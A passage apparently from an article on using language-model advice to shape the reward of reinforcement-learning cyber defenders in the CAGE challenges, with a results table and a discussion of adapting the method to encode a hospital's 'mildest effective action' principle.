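The table shows the average points lost per episode after 300,000 training steps. The last column shows the best of several versions that used a formula instead of a language model to reward reductions in the visible threat.

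| Challenge and attacker | With advice | Standard training | Formula-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 1, B-line | 22.3 | 25.9 | 34.4 |
| CAGE 1, Meander | 9.7 | 27.7 | 18.0 |
| CAGE 2, B-line | 17.9 | 21.5 | 24.7 |
| CAGE 2, Meander | 28.6 | 30.4 | 34.2 |

The advice also made learning faster. After 100,000 steps against B-line in CAGE 2, the advised defender lost 61.3 points and the standard one lost 89.7. By the end of training, the gap in CAGE 2 was small, and each evaluation used only 20 episodes. Le and Stadler's best defender lost less against B-line, but it had trained for much longer.

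Martinez and colleagues tested defence performance, not ethics. They measured total reward and didn't report how many users lost service or whether a milder response would have worked. The same method could still be used to teach a defender an ethical principle. The hospital could tell the language model which machines patients depend on and ask it to recommend the mildest action likely to succeed. Staff could review the recommendations before they affected training, and the trained defender would respond without waiting for a language model.

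The bonus would probably have to be much larger to enforce a principle. CAGE 2 deducts 1 point for a restoration, which is a hundred times the maximum bonus unless the training software rescales the reward first. In the hospital, a bonus of 0.01 for removing the process would raise the threshold for isolation only from 0.5 to 0.5007. Raising it to 0.75 would take a bonus of 3.5. The bonus is deliberately small to limit the damage from bad advice, and a larger one would give the language model's mistakes more influence.

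The program also stores advice by machine rather than by situation, so it could record "remove, don't isolate" for the records server but not "isolate only when no surgery is under way". Its defaults favour Restore, the more disruptive action. If the language model doesn't mention a machine to which a compromise has just spread, the program gives Restore the full bonus there. Even when the model does give advice, Restore has a higher fallback weight than Remove. To encode necessity, a designer would have to reverse these defaults so that the defender learned to try the milder action first.
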